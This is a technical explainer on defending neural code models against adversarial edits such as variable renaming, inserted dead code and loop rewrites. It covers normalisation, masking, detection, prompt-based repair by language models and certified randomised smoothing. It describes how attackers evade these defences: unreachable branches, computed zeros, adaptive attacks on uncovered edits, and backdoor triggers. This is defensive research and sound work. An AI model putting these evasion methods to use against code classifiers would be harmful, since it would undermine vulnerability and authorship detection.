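```java
int f(int[] v0) {
    int v1 = 0;
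    int v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < v0.length) {
        v1 += v0[v2];
        v2++;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

The tool has to delete the unused variable before it renames the others. Otherwise, `upperhexdigits` would become `v1` and `sum` would become `v2`, and the two programs would no longer match.

Renaming variables by order of appearance also creates a weakness. If the attacker declares `i` before `sum`, the two variables swap names throughout the canonical form. As with the grey image, a small edit to the source has a larger effect after squeezing.

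Masking avoids this problem by replacing every variable with the same symbol:

```java
int f(int[] UNK) {
    int UNK = 0;
    int UNK = 0;
    while (UNK < UNK.length) {
        UNK += UNK[UNK];
        UNK++;
    }
    return UNK;
}
```

This text would not compile, but it does not need to run. Swapping the two declarations now changes nothing. However, masking hides which variable is which. A method that ended with `return i` would return the length of the array rather than its sum, yet its masked form would be identical. In the canonical form with numbered names, the last line would be `return v2` instead of `return v1`.

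Yefet and colleagues tried masking in two ways on code2vec. One puts the masking step in front of a normally trained model. The other also masks the training programs, so that the new model learns to use other clues. They describe both as fully robust by construction, and that holds for renaming. It does not strictly follow for dead code, because masking turns an inserted declaration into `int UNK;`, so the attacker can still add the statement but can no longer choose the name.

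Yefet and colleagues also tried a milder squeezer, a smaller vocabulary. It keeps only the most frequent names, such as the top 10,000, and replaces every other name with UNK. They reasoned that common names appear often enough in training for the model to learn stable vectors for them. But the attacker can still choose among the remaining names. If `prices` is in the vocabulary and `ttypes` is not, renaming one to the other still changes the model's input. On code2vec, a smaller vocabulary gave almost no protection against renaming.

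### Why a canonical form stops the attack

Let $Q(c)$ be the set of programs that an attacker can produce from program $c$, and let $S$ be a squeezer that gives them all the same form as $c$. For any model $f$,

$$S(c') = S(c) \;\text{ for all } c' \in Q(c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(S(c')) = f(S(c)) \;\text{ for all } c' \in Q(c)$$

The model receives the same input either way, so it returns the same output, regardless of its weights or how it was trained. Even an attacker who knows the weights and the squeezer, and has unlimited computing power, cannot change the prediction with a permitted edit, though the prediction may be wrong to begin with. Adversarial training offers no comparable guarantee, since its results depend on how well a search performed.

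Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, express the argument using a graph. Each program is a node, and an edge joins two programs if a single permitted edit turns one into the other. Programs connected by a chain of edits form a component. A squeezer satisfies the condition above if it returns the same program from a component for every program in it.

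This construction would fail for images. A chain of tiny brightness changes connects any picture to any other, so the whole graph is one component, and a squeezer that ignored every tiny change would have to return the same picture for all inputs. Image squeezing can therefore make attacks harder but not impossible. Renaming variables doesn't create this problem, because a sorting method remains the same sorting method however many times an attacker renames its variables.

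### Programs with different labels can share a form

A squeezer that returned an empty file for every program would make the model perfectly robust but useless, because the model would give every program the same answer. Any squeezer has this problem to some degree. The model must give the same answer to all programs that are squeezed to the same form, so if two of them have different correct labels, it will get at least one wrong.

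Wang and colleagues calculate the best accuracy that is possible in these conditions. If $\mu(c)$ is the probability of encountering program $c$, the most that any model can achieve is

$$\sum_{C} \; \max_{l} \; \sum_{c \in C} \mu(c) \, \Pr(y = l \mid c)$$

where the first sum runs over the components $C$, and $l$ is the label that the model gives to the whole component. Suppose that one component contains 100 test programs: 60 by an author who writes `for` loops and 40 by another who writes the same code with `while` loops. After squeezing, a model can get at most 60 right. A model that looked at the loops could get all 100 right on unmodified code. Under attack it would get none right, because the attacker can swap the loops in every program.

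Wang and colleagues prove that, if every edit is reversible, the best achievable accuracy under attack is the same for normalisation and for adversarial training. The loss in accuracy therefore comes from requiring robustness itself.

When an attacker can make an edit but not undo it, normalisation can reduce accuracy more than necessary. Wang and colleagues give an example with three programs, two common ones that each account for 49% of cases and a rare one that accounts for 2%. The attacker can turn the rare program into either common one but cannot change the common ones. A model that ignores the rare program and labels the common ones correctly is right in 98% of cases under attack. Normalisation puts all three programs in one component, so if their labels differ, the model is right in only 49% of cases.

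How much harm squeezing does also depends on the task. Names are of little use for judging whether two methods do the same thing, but they are very useful for predicting what a programmer would call them. A rule that suits one task can also remove information that another needs. To identify who wrote a program, Wang and colleagues convert all integer types to `long long`, the widest standard integer type in C++. In vulnerability detection, this could erase the evidence of an overflow, where a number grows too large for its type.

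### Rewrites that no tool can standardise

The invariance argument covers only the edits that the squeezer cancels. Rice's theorem, a result in computability, rules out a squeezer that cancels every edit that preserves behaviour. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have the property or none do.

A squeezer $S$ that always finishes and gives all equivalent programs the same form must give every program the same form, as the one that returned an empty file did. If $k$ is one of its forms, checking whether $S(c) = k$ decides a property that depends only on what $c$ computes. By Rice's theorem, a decidable property of this kind holds for every program or for none, and this one holds for at least one. The same reasoning applies to any classifier that always returns a label, even after adversarial training: if no behaviour-preserving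 edit can change its label, it gives every program the same label.

Useful squeezers therefore make only a limited set of edits, and dead code shows where the limit falls. A tool can delete `int upperhexdigits;` after checking that the name occurs nowhere else. To delete `int x = readNext();`, it must also check that the call to `readNext` has no side effects, even if the program never uses `x`. Both checks take one pass through the program.

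It is harder to determine whether a statement can ever run. A tool can easily delete a block that begins with `if (false)`, but an attacker could instead write `if ((n * n + n) % 2 == 1)`. This condition is never true, because $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ and one of two consecutive integers is even, but a tool needs some arithmetic to detect that. If the inserted code comes after a call to a function that might run forever, deciding whether the program reaches it means deciding whether the function finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Yefet and colleagues write that deleting unused variables would seem to stop their own attack, but that detecting unreachable code is undecidable.

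An attacker can also make a useless variable look useful. After `int upperhexdigits = 0;`, the line `sum += upperhexdigits;` leaves the total unchanged, but the variable now occurs twice, so it passes the simple check. A better tool could trace the constant 0 through the program and delete both lines, but the attacker could then compute the zero in a way the tool cannot trace.

### A normaliser tested against a search

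Even for a limited list of edits, finding the exact canonical form can take too long. A program with 20 loops, each written as a `for` or a `while`, has over a million variants from that choice alone. Wang and colleagues therefore built a faster approximation, FastNorm, which applies each rule in only one direction. It turns `for` into `while` but never the reverse, splits compound `if` conditions, replaces C input and output calls with their C++ equivalents, and deletes unused variables and functions. Each step lowers a count of features such as `for` loops, so a program with a count of 12 needs at most 12 steps.

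The test of FastNorm used C++ files by 204 Google Code Jam entrants and the tree-search attack by Quiring and colleagues, which has 42 kinds of edit. FastNorm covers 35 of them. It leaves out variable and function names because they are strong evidence of who wrote a program. The models were a random forest and a recurrent network, both retrained on normalised programs. The table gives their accuracy on unmodified code and under three versions of the attack.

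| Model | Clean | The 35 covered edits | All 42 edits | The 7 uncovered edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, undefended | 90.4% | 13.2% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Random forest, normalised | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.2% | 37.3% |
| Recurrent network, undefended | 88.4% | 21.1% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| Recurrent network, adversarial training | 76.7% | 30.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Recurrent network, normalised | 78.7% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 49.9% |

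If FastNorm produced an exact canonical form, the first two columns would be equal for the normalised models. They differ by 3.8 and 5.0 points because FastNorm failed to reverse some covered edits.

The last column shows the adaptive attack, which starts from the normalised program and uses only seven edits, all of which FastNorm ignores. It lowered accuracy far more than the attack with all 42 edits, even though the 42 include those seven. The larger search probably spent most of its effort on edits that FastNorm then reversed. The recurrent network's accuracy was 71.5% under the full attack and 49.9% under the adaptive one, so testing with the full attack alone would have overstated its robustness.

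Normalisation outperformed adversarial training in every column, but the comparison is uneven. The full tree search looks 25 steps ahead and was too slow to train against, so Wang and colleagues used a weaker version that looked five steps ahead. The adversarially trained network reached about 60% accuracy against the weaker search and 25.1% against the full one. Even with the weaker search, training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Adversarial training might do better on a task where attacks are quick to generate.

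Wang and colleagues also propose, but did not test, combining the two defences by normalising code to undo the edits that a tool can reverse, then training adversarially against the rest. For authorship, that would mean standardising the loops and training on renamed variables.

### Normalisers in recent work

Research from 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of this defence, mostly for other purposes. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether language models can recognise their own code. They built a Python normaliser that removes comments and type annotations, renames local variables `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the program in a standard layout. The programs passed their tests at the same rate after normalisation. In ten of twelve repeated experiments, language models did no better than chance at recognising their own normalised code. But a simple classifier trained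 on the normalised code could still tell most pairs of authors apart.

This kind of normalisation therefore leaves enough information for a trained model to use, but an attacker could alter some of that information, such as the structure of the code. Barkhordar and Thapa did not test such attacks. A normaliser can also easily go wrong. Their first version failed to rename the parameters of lambda expressions (small unnamed functions) and the names of nested functions, and the next one broke imports inside functions. If a normaliser were used as a defence, an attacker could still choose any name it missed.

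A normaliser can also reduce a model's performance if the model has not trained with it. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested models under different rules for spaces and line breaks. PDBERT, which had trained on code with line breaks, performed about 6.9% worse when the researchers removed them from the test programs. Removing line breaks does not change how most C code behaves, so even a squeezer that preserves a program's behaviour may require retraining the model.

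Another option is to ask a large language model to rewrite the program in a standard way. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tests this against the hidden triggers of backdoor attacks. DeepSeek-V3 disrupted 100% of the triggers made of dead code but only 54.17% of those made of equivalent rewrites. Backdoors are a different threat, but the result suggests that language models, too, leave many rewrites in place. They also don't guarantee the same output for two equivalent versions of a program, and an attacker could search for edits that steer the rewriting.

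### Detection is largely untested on code

Yefet and colleagues use squeezing for correction, as do Wang and colleagues. Both groups run the model on the simplified program and accept its answer. Neither group tests the detector that Xu and colleagues recommend for images, and nor do the recent studies of normalisers, so whether detection works for code models is mostly an open question.

The method would carry over easily to code. The system would run the model on the program as submitted and again on its masked or canonical form, then flag the program if the predictions differed too much. The model could keep using names in every program that passed the check, whereas correction by masking removes them from all programs, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

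A squeezer that removes too much also changes the model's predictions for unmodified inputs, so the detection threshold has to be higher. When Xu and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour, the threshold rose to 1.9997 out of a possible 2, and the detector caught only 1.3% of successful attacks. Masking every name in a program could have the same effect on a code model that learned to rely on names. Training the model on both original and masked programs might help, but that would give up the convenience of leaving the model unchanged.

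The other difficulty is the model's accuracy. In a follow-up paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used a weaker CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on only 78.3% of unmodified images. Their detector raised false alarms on 20.27% of unmodified images, compared with 1.73% for MNIST. They attribute the higher CIFAR-10 rate to the model's unstable predictions. CodeBERT is even less accurate on vulnerability prediction, at 64%, so a detector built on it might flag a large share of unmodified code.

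## Removing or repairing only the suspicious parts

A more selective defence than masking every name is to change only the part of a program that seems suspicious. This defence can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm and change a harmless program. Depending on how the defence responds, a false alarm may remove one name, prevent the model from answering or make its answer wrong.

### Masking the name that stands out

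The names in a method usually belong together. A sorting method might contain `array`, `temp` and `swapped`, while `ttypes`, the name that fooled code2vec, has little to do with any of them. Yefet and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It finds the variable whose vector in code2vec lies farthest from the average of the other symbols:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in \mathrm{Var}(c)} \left\| \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Sym}(c)| - 1} \sum_{v \in \mathrm{Sym}(c),\, v \neq z} \mathrm{vec}(v) \;-\; \mathrm{vec}(z) \right\|_2$$

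Here $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is the set of variables in program $c$, and $\mathrm{Sym}(c)$ is the set of all its identifiers and literals. If the distance for $z^*$ exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the detector replaces that variable with UNK. Otherwise it leaves the program unchanged.

Suppose that vectors had only two entries and that an attacked method contained the variables `i`, `temp` and `ttypes` and the field `length`, whose vector was (3, 2). The field counts towards the averages, but the detector can mask only variables.

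| Variable | Vector | Average of the other three symbols | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | (1, 1) | (1.33, 2.33) | 1.37 |
| `temp` | (2, 0) | (1.00, 2.67) | 2.85 |
| `ttypes` | (−1, 5) | (2.00, 1.00) | 5.00 |

With $\sigma = 2.7$, the value Yefet and colleagues used, the detector masks `ttypes`. The distance for `temp` is also above the threshold, but the detector masks only the farthest variable. (The published formula divides by the total number of symbols, including $z$, which would make the largest distance 4.93.) If the method still had its original name `array`, at (2, 2), the largest distance would be 1.67, for `temp`, and the detector would mask nothing.

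Yefet and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data. The defence raised robustness to untargeted renaming from 6% to about 74% and lowered F1 on unmodified code by about 2%. Robustness to an inserted unused variable reached 96.73%, probably because masking an inserted name leaves all the original names in place, whereas masking a replacement name such as `ttypes` does not restore the original, `array`.

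The protection also depended on which wrong label the attacker wanted. Robustness to renames targeting `mergeFrom` rose from 10.39% to 99.98%, but only from 55.65% to 60.27% for `load`. The names that push code2vec towards `load` may be common ones that fit in with most code.

A false alarm hides one harmless name from the model. In a long method, the other names usually make up for the loss, but in a method with a single variable, the result is the same as masking every variable. The detector masks at most one variable, so an attacker who renames two will get at least one new name through. An attacker who knew about the detector could also choose only names that stay within its threshold.

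### Pruning the program and declining to answer

After the detector masks a suspicious name, the model still reads the rest of the program, and any part of it can affect the prediction. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, reduced this dependence by removing the parts of the program not needed for the prediction.

The task was to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript, where programmers often leave them out. For each position in a program, the model chooses among nine labels, such as string, number or "other". A short function shows why most of a program is irrelevant to any one prediction:

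```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

In the paper's illustration, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` makes the model predict that its type is number instead of string. The change also makes the model less certain about the type of `parseInt`, even though the function's name and two arguments are enough to determine it.

**Learning to abstain.** The model gets an extra label, "abstain", and a loss that gives partial credit for using it:

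$$J = -\ln\left(o \, p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $o$ is a weight. Training begins with $o$ equal to the number of labels. At $o = 9$, moving probability from "abstain" to the correct label lowers the loss sharply, so the model learns to guess. Training then gradually reduces $o$ to 1, where "abstain" and the correct label count equally and only probability on wrong labels raises the loss. If the model gives 0.2 to the correct label, 0.7 to "abstain" and 0.1 to wrong labels, the loss at $o = 1$ is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. After training, Bielik and Vechev set a confidence threshold that gives the accuracy they want, and the model answers only when its confidence is above that threshold.

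**Removing irrelevant connections.** A graph neural network passes information between nodes only along edges. Bielik and Vechev use the gradient of the loss to measure how much each node matters to a prediction. A solver then finds a minimal set of edge types that still connects the important nodes to the node being predicted, and the method deletes edges of every other type. In their example, the prediction is for node 1, and the only other node that matters is node 6. The solver keeps the two edge types on the path from node 6 to node 1, which cuts off the branch below node 2.

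The rule for keeping an edge uses only the kind of edge and the syntactic kinds of the two nodes it joins, such as "identifier" or "block". It does not use names, so an attacker cannot change which edges are kept by renaming something. The rule is also somewhat coarse. In the example, it keeps an unneeded edge elsewhere in the graph because that edge has the same type as one on the path.

Adversarial training then exposes the model to the harmful edits that are still possible in the smaller graph. It tries 20 random sets of edits per sample, including edits that change what the program computes but not the type, such as replacing the number 2 with 7. The method then prunes the graph again and repeats the cycle until the graph stops shrinking.

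The trained model adds its high-confidence type predictions to the program, and a new model trains on the remaining positions. Once `parseInt` is annotated as returning a number, for example, the next model can infer that `v` is a number too. The models must train one after another, so ten take about ten times as long as one.

The table gives accuracy on unmodified code, then robustness. Bielik and Vechev define robustness as the share of all positions where no edit they tried produced a wrong answer. For a model that always answers, this is its accuracy under attack.

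| Model | Normal training | Adversarial training only | Full method, always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% / 44.9% | 87.5% / 51.9% | – |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% / 52.4% | 87.1% / 55.1% | – |
| GCN | 82.6% / 49.1% | 81.9% / 49.3% | – |
| GNT | 89.3% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 50.0% | 86.6% / 62.3% |
| GGNN | 86.7% / 52.1% | 86.1% / 57.9% | 87.7% / 67.0% |

Adversarial training alone added between 0.2 and 7 points of robustness. The full method added about 15 points for both GNT (a graph version of the transformer) and GGNN. GGNN also became slightly more accurate on unmodified code. These results do not separate the effects of pruning and training several models. The test used random search with 1,300 attempts per position, so a gradient-guided attack might have found more errors.

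### Accuracy must be read with coverage

In the last column of the table, a final model answers wherever the earlier ones abstain. When Bielik and Vechev left that model out and required near-perfect accuracy, GNT reached 99.93% accuracy and 99.98% robustness. But it abstained on about 70% of positions, and abstentions count as robust, so a model that always abstained would score 100% on robustness.

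The next table compares the GGNN, which always answers, with the GNT, which can abstain. It gives approximate outcomes per 1,000 positions, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN, unmodified code | 877 | 123 | 0 |
| GGNN, under attack | 670 | 330 | 0 |
| Abstaining GNT, unmodified code | 293 | under 1 | 706 |
| Abstaining GNT, under attack | 264 | under 1 | 735 |

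The model with 99.98% robustness gives fewer than half as many correct answers under attack as the one with 67.0%, but it is almost never wrong when it answers. The positions it answers are probably the easiest. In the paper's illustration, the confident predictions include the constants `1` and `16`, whose type does not depend on any name. Training several models increased coverage, as a single model answered only 17% to 20% of positions.

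The attack also turned 29 correct answers into abstentions, so an attacker can still stop the model from answering. In a code editor, the programmer would only lose a type hint. In a vulnerability detector, if a person reviews the unanswered cases, the attacker wastes that person's time. If the system lets them through, an abstention is as useful to the attacker as a wrong label. False alarms also make the model abstain unnecessarily on unmodified code, and at a false-alarm rate of 70%, the reviewer would have to check most of it.

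Pruning could also make it possible to prove that some predictions withstand renaming. Bielik and Vechev note that the remaining graph is sometimes small enough for a program to try every permitted rename and check the prediction each time, but they did not do this.

### CodeDenoise

Both of these methods remove information, whereas CodeDenoise replaces a suspicious name with a better one. It works on a deployed model without retraining it. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), two of whom also worked on the CODA attack, introduced it in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*. They aimed mainly to fix ordinary errors, where a name happens to mislead the model without any attacker being involved.

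In one example, CodeBERT labelled a Python bubble sort program "selection sort", apparently because of a variable called `a1_selection`. CodeDenoise renamed the variable `count`, and CodeBERT then gave the correct label. The choice of variable and the choice of name both mattered, since replacing any of the other five identifiers did not correct the label, and neither did giving `a1_selection` any of 20 random names.

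CodeDenoise first has to decide whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, since nobody knows the correct label of a new program. It makes as many copies of the program as there are identifiers and renames one randomly chosen identifier in each. If the most common prediction for the copies differs from the original prediction, it treats the latter as suspect. For example, CodeBERT might label a program with six identifiers "selection sort" but label four of its six copies "bubble sort".

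CodeDenoise then ranks the identifiers by their attention weights, which determine how strongly each token in a transformer influences the others. It averages each token's weight over all layers, and an identifier that occurs several times gets the highest of its averages. If a variable's two occurrences average 0.20 and 0.10, its score is 0.20.

Finally, it works down the ranking and repairs one identifier at a time:

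1. Hide every occurrence of the identifier and ask a second model to suggest a name that fits the gap. This is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on programs that the main model classifies correctly.
2. Skip the suggestion if the program already uses that name.
3. Run the main model on the renamed program. If the label changes, stop and return the new label.
4. If the label stays the same but the model has become less confident in it, keep the new name and move on to the next identifier. Otherwise, restore the old name first.

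CodeDenoise accepts the first label that differs from the original prediction, although the new label may also be wrong. If no rename changes the label, it returns the original prediction. The renaming loop closely resembles ALERT's greedy attack, except that it targets a prediction already flagged as suspicious.

Tian and colleagues tested CodeDenoise on 18 models, made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on six datasets. On average, it corrected 21.91% of wrong predictions and made 0.09% of correct ones wrong. It took 0.48 seconds per program on a single consumer graphics card. The share of errors it corrected ranged from 5.12% to 40.91%, but the highest figure comes from an authorship test with only 132 files and therefore few errors to correct.

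The check for likely errors accounts for the low rate of spoiled predictions. In defect prediction, when Tian and colleagues ran the repair step on every program, it spoiled 13.32% of correct predictions, compared with 0.28% when the check was used. When they gave the repair step exactly the programs that the models had got wrong, it corrected 40.67% of them, compared with 21.12% for the complete system. The table applies these averages to 1,000 programs, about 840 of which the models would originally get right.

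| | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only suspect programs | 34 | 2 | +32 |
| Repair every program | 65 | 112 | −47 |

Without the check, CodeDenoise would do more harm than good, because its search for renames that change the label can also make a correct label wrong. The check can easily miss an error caused by a single misleading name, because with six copies of a program that has six identifiers, only about one copy will rename any particular variable. Allowing up to five renames per copy raised the share of errors corrected to 26.08%, but it also tripled the share of spoiled predictions to 0.29% and took 1.70 seconds per program. Making five times as many copies instead corrected 25.99% of errors without spoiling more predictions, and took about as long.

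A false alarm sends a correct prediction to the repair step, which may replace it with a wrong one. Usually, though, the repair step leaves a correct label unchanged, and the false alarm only wastes time.

Tian and colleagues ran only a small test against deliberate attacks, using ALERT's adversarial examples for the three defect-prediction models. CodeDenoise flagged 90.59% of these programs as suspect and repaired 56.17%. If ALERT stops as soon as the label changes, that would explain the high detection rate, because the program would be so close to the boundary between labels that many random renames would change the label back. The examples came from a static attack, but an attacker could keep searching until the wrong label was more stable. CodeDenoise only renames identifiers, so it would not repair a structural edit such as CODA's loop changes. It also needs access to attention weights,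 which a customer of a closed commercial model does not have.

### Asking a language model to undo the edits

Customers of a closed model can change only what they send to it, so *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind MHM) puts the defence in the prompt. The models had to pick a Python function's name from 500 candidates. The adversarial examples came from a white-box attack by Srikant and colleagues on a small seq2seq model. The attack made up to five edits per program, including renames, added print statements and branches that never run.

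One defence added edited programs with their correct names to the examples in the prompt. In another, the prompt included an instruction to remove print statements and branches that never run before choosing a name. The model did this without writing out the repaired program, which saved a second query. The researchers also showed GPT-4 an original program, an edited version and a list of possible edits, and had it write the instructions. GPT-4's instructions covered more kinds of edit and included a requirement to preserve the program's logic.

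The table gives attack success rates. The numbers in brackets are the share of unmodified programs that the model named correctly without the defence and still named correctly with it.

| Model | No defence | Edited examples | Handwritten instructions | GPT-4's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.49% | 30.15% (93.57%) | 24.71% (92.59%) | 6.07% (94.30%) |
| GPT-4 | 21.04% | 14.63% (91.94%) | 16.57% (91.79%) | 3.86% (94.96%) |
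| Claude Instant 1 | 25.11% | 9.70% (90.51%) | 19.20% (79.75%) | – |
| Claude 2 | 22.99% | 10.91% (86.58%) | 20.97% (82.38%) | – |

GPT-4's instructions worked best on both models tested. The prompt had an advantage because it listed the kinds of edit that the attack used. When GPT-4 was given only example programs and had to infer the edits, the attack success rate was still low, at 4.30% for GPT-4 and 10.48% for GPT-3.5. However, these were static attacks prepared on another model, and the researchers did not search for edits that would work despite the instructions.

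A false alarm here means that the model "repairs" an unmodified program and then gives it the wrong name. With GPT-4's instructions, GPT-4 lost 5.04% of its correct answers on unmodified code. Whether the protection is worth this cost depends on the share $p$ of incoming programs that an attacker has edited. Among programs that GPT-4 originally named correctly, the defence reduces errors only if

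$$0.0504\,(1-p) + 0.0386\,p < 0.2104\,p$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 23%. For Claude 2 with the handwritten instructions, the same calculation gives about 90%. These thresholds may be too high, because the calculation ignores any programs that the model originally named incorrectly and the new prompt helped it get right. A single missed attack may also do far more harm than a wrong name for an ordinary function. Still, an operator who expects few attacks would do better to apply such a prompt only to programs that another check has flagged.

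Zhang and colleagues also told the models they could answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did so on 83.20% of the attacked programs, which cut the attack success rate to 6.43%. But it also abstained on 27.8% of unmodified programs, and its accuracy on them fell from 60.7% to 40.6%. GPT-4 never abstained in this test. Bielik and Vechev could train a model to abstain and choose the threshold afterwards, but a prompt doesn't give that kind of control. Asking the models for a confidence score did not help either, because the scores had little relation to how consistent the answers were.

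These models have long since been replaced, and later work has tested the idea in other ways. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) uses a language model to clean the program before a smaller code model reads it. In one example, an attack renamed the Java function `float4` to `f256` and its parameter `d` to `j`. The smaller model's summary changed from "Calculate a float floating point number" to "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". The language model then renamed the function to `calculateFloat` and the parameters to `byte1` through `byte4`, and the smaller model produced "Calculate a float from four bytes", which is arguably better than the original summary.

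The language model replaced nearly every name in the function, although the attack had changed only two. The repair also depends on the language model interpreting the code correctly. If it had misinterpreted the function, the new names would have contained the mistake, and the smaller model would probably have repeated it.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests two prompts meant to stop confusing variable names from misleading models. One includes examples of edited programs with correct answers. The other warns the model that someone may have altered the names and tells it to replace them with anonymous ones before answering. Neither prompt closed the performance gap between programs with original names and those with confusing ones. This may be partly because the confusing names stay in the prompt while the model works. Masking the names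 beforehand would keep them out of the model's input.

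## Random renaming with a majority vote

Randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition, alters the input at random many times, runs the model on every copy and returns the most common label. Normalisers and repair steps, by contrast, usually clean a program once and use a single prediction. With smoothing, an attack changes the result only if it still works on most of the altered copies. For some kinds of random change, the margin of the vote can also be used to prove that no small attack can change the label.

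In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this technique to code with a system called ENBECOME. It needs only the model's predicted labels, so a customer could use it with a closed model. They describe it as the first certified defence for neural code models. Malware detectors already had similar certificates, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several, but those detectors read a file's bytes or features extracted from it. Masking every variable, as Yefet and colleagues did, also rules out attacks that rename variables and needs no vote, but ENBECOME aims to keep more of the information in the names.

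### Voting on altered copies

In the paper's example, CodeBERT correctly flags a C function that may return a dangling pointer, which points to memory the program has already freed. Renaming the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState` makes CodeBERT miss the defect. ENBECOME treats every incoming program the same way, whether or not someone has attacked it:

1. Choose 90% of the program's identifiers at random.
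2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each chosen identifier, and use the new spelling wherever the identifier occurs. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`.
3. Run the model on this copy and record the label.
4. Repeat until there are 100 labels, then return the most common one.

The number of character edits grows with the length of the name. A setting called the perturbation rate controls the proportion.

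The method relies on adversarial examples being fragile. When Han and colleagues made randomly renamed copies of adversarial examples, most of the copies got the correct label. CodeDenoise, from Tian and colleagues, also takes a vote over randomly renamed copies, but it uses the vote only to find likely errors and gives no certificate.

### Deriving the certified radius

The certificate adapts one for images from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019). Their system keeps a few random pixels in each copy of an image and blanks out the rest. For code, suppose program $c$ has $h$ identifiers, and each copy keeps $k$ of them and replaces the others with UNK. Let $p_y(c)$ be the share of all possible copies that the model labels $y$.

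An attacker renames $r$ identifiers, which gives the program $c'$. Now compare a copy of $c$ with the copy of $c'$ that keeps the same positions. If none of the kept positions is among the $r$ that the attacker changed, the two copies are identical and get the same label. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the kept positions, and $\binom{h-r}{k}$ of them avoid every changed name. The share of copies that still show at least one changed name is therefore

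$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-r}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

This is the overlap term. At worst, the attacker flips every copy that shows a changed name and previously had the correct label:

$$p_y(c') \ge p_y(c) - \Pr(\text{label } y \text{ and a changed name is visible})$$

Levine and Feizi replace the last term with $\beta$, which is never smaller. Han and colleagues subtract slightly less, by multiplying $\beta$ by an upper bound on the vote share. They certify $r$ changes if

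$$\underline{p} - \beta\,\overline{p} > 0.5$$

where $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are lower and upper bounds on $p_y(c)$. The bounds allow for the fact that the system draws only a sample of the possible copies. If $n_y$ of $n$ copies get label $y$, they are the 0.001 and 0.999 quantiles of a beta distribution with parameters $n_y$ and $n - n_y + 1$. Even when all 100 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.933.

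Suppose a program has ten identifiers, each copy keeps one, and the vote bounds are 0.90 and 0.99. With $k = 1$, the overlap term is $r/10$. The last two columns give the remaining vote share under each rule.

| Names changed | Overlap $\beta$ | $0.90 - 0.99\beta$ | $0.90 - \beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.603 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.504 | 0.50 |
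| 5 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.40 |

The ENBECOME rule certifies four changes but not five, so the certified radius is 4. The older rule certifies only three, because a share of exactly one half is not a majority.

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system samples only 100. If the correct label had 50.4% of the full vote on a yes-or-no question, a sample of 100 would give the wrong label a majority more than 40% of the time. Levine and Feizi therefore let the classifier abstain when the leading labels are too close to tell which one leads.

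### Kept names or altered names

The ENBECOME paper introduces its index set as the identifiers that the system alters, but the proof treats the same set as the identifiers that it keeps. The certificate depends on which is meant. With ten identifiers, ENBECOME alters nine and keeps one. If $k$ counts the kept names, the radius is 4, as above. If $k$ counts the altered names, then $k = 9$, and a single rename gives

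$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\binom{9}{9}}{\binom{10}{9}} = 0.9, \qquad 0.90 - 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.009$$

so not even one change is certified. Only the kept names make sense in the proof, because two copies are identical only when every changed name is hidden. The published radii also fit this reading, since the other would give almost every program a radius of zero.

The radius averaged 1.63 in defect detection, where programs had an average of 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 in clone detection, where they had 8.20. When Han and colleagues divided each program's radius by its number of identifiers, the averages were 29% and 31%. If each copy keeps one name, a unanimous vote of 100 copies could certify changes to at most about 43% of the names, so these figures are fairly close to the maximum. Another table in the paper lists a radius of 1.85 and a share of 22% for CodeBERT in defect detection, with no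 explanation for the difference.

The radii may also be too high by one. The published algorithm increases $r$ until the condition fails and then returns the first value that fails, which would be 5 in the example. In the accompanying text, the guarantee covers only fewer than $r$ changes, but the abstract gives 1.63 as the number of changes the model withstands. If the averages use the returned values, the true average for defect detection could be as low as 0.63.

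### Traces of the attacker's names

A more serious problem is that ENBECOME does not hide the names it alters. Suppose an attacker has renamed `inverse` to `CPUArchState`. Replacing the name with UNK would give identical copies of the original and attacked programs, but inserting one character might produce `invQerse` and `CPUArcQhState`, which are still different inputs to the model.

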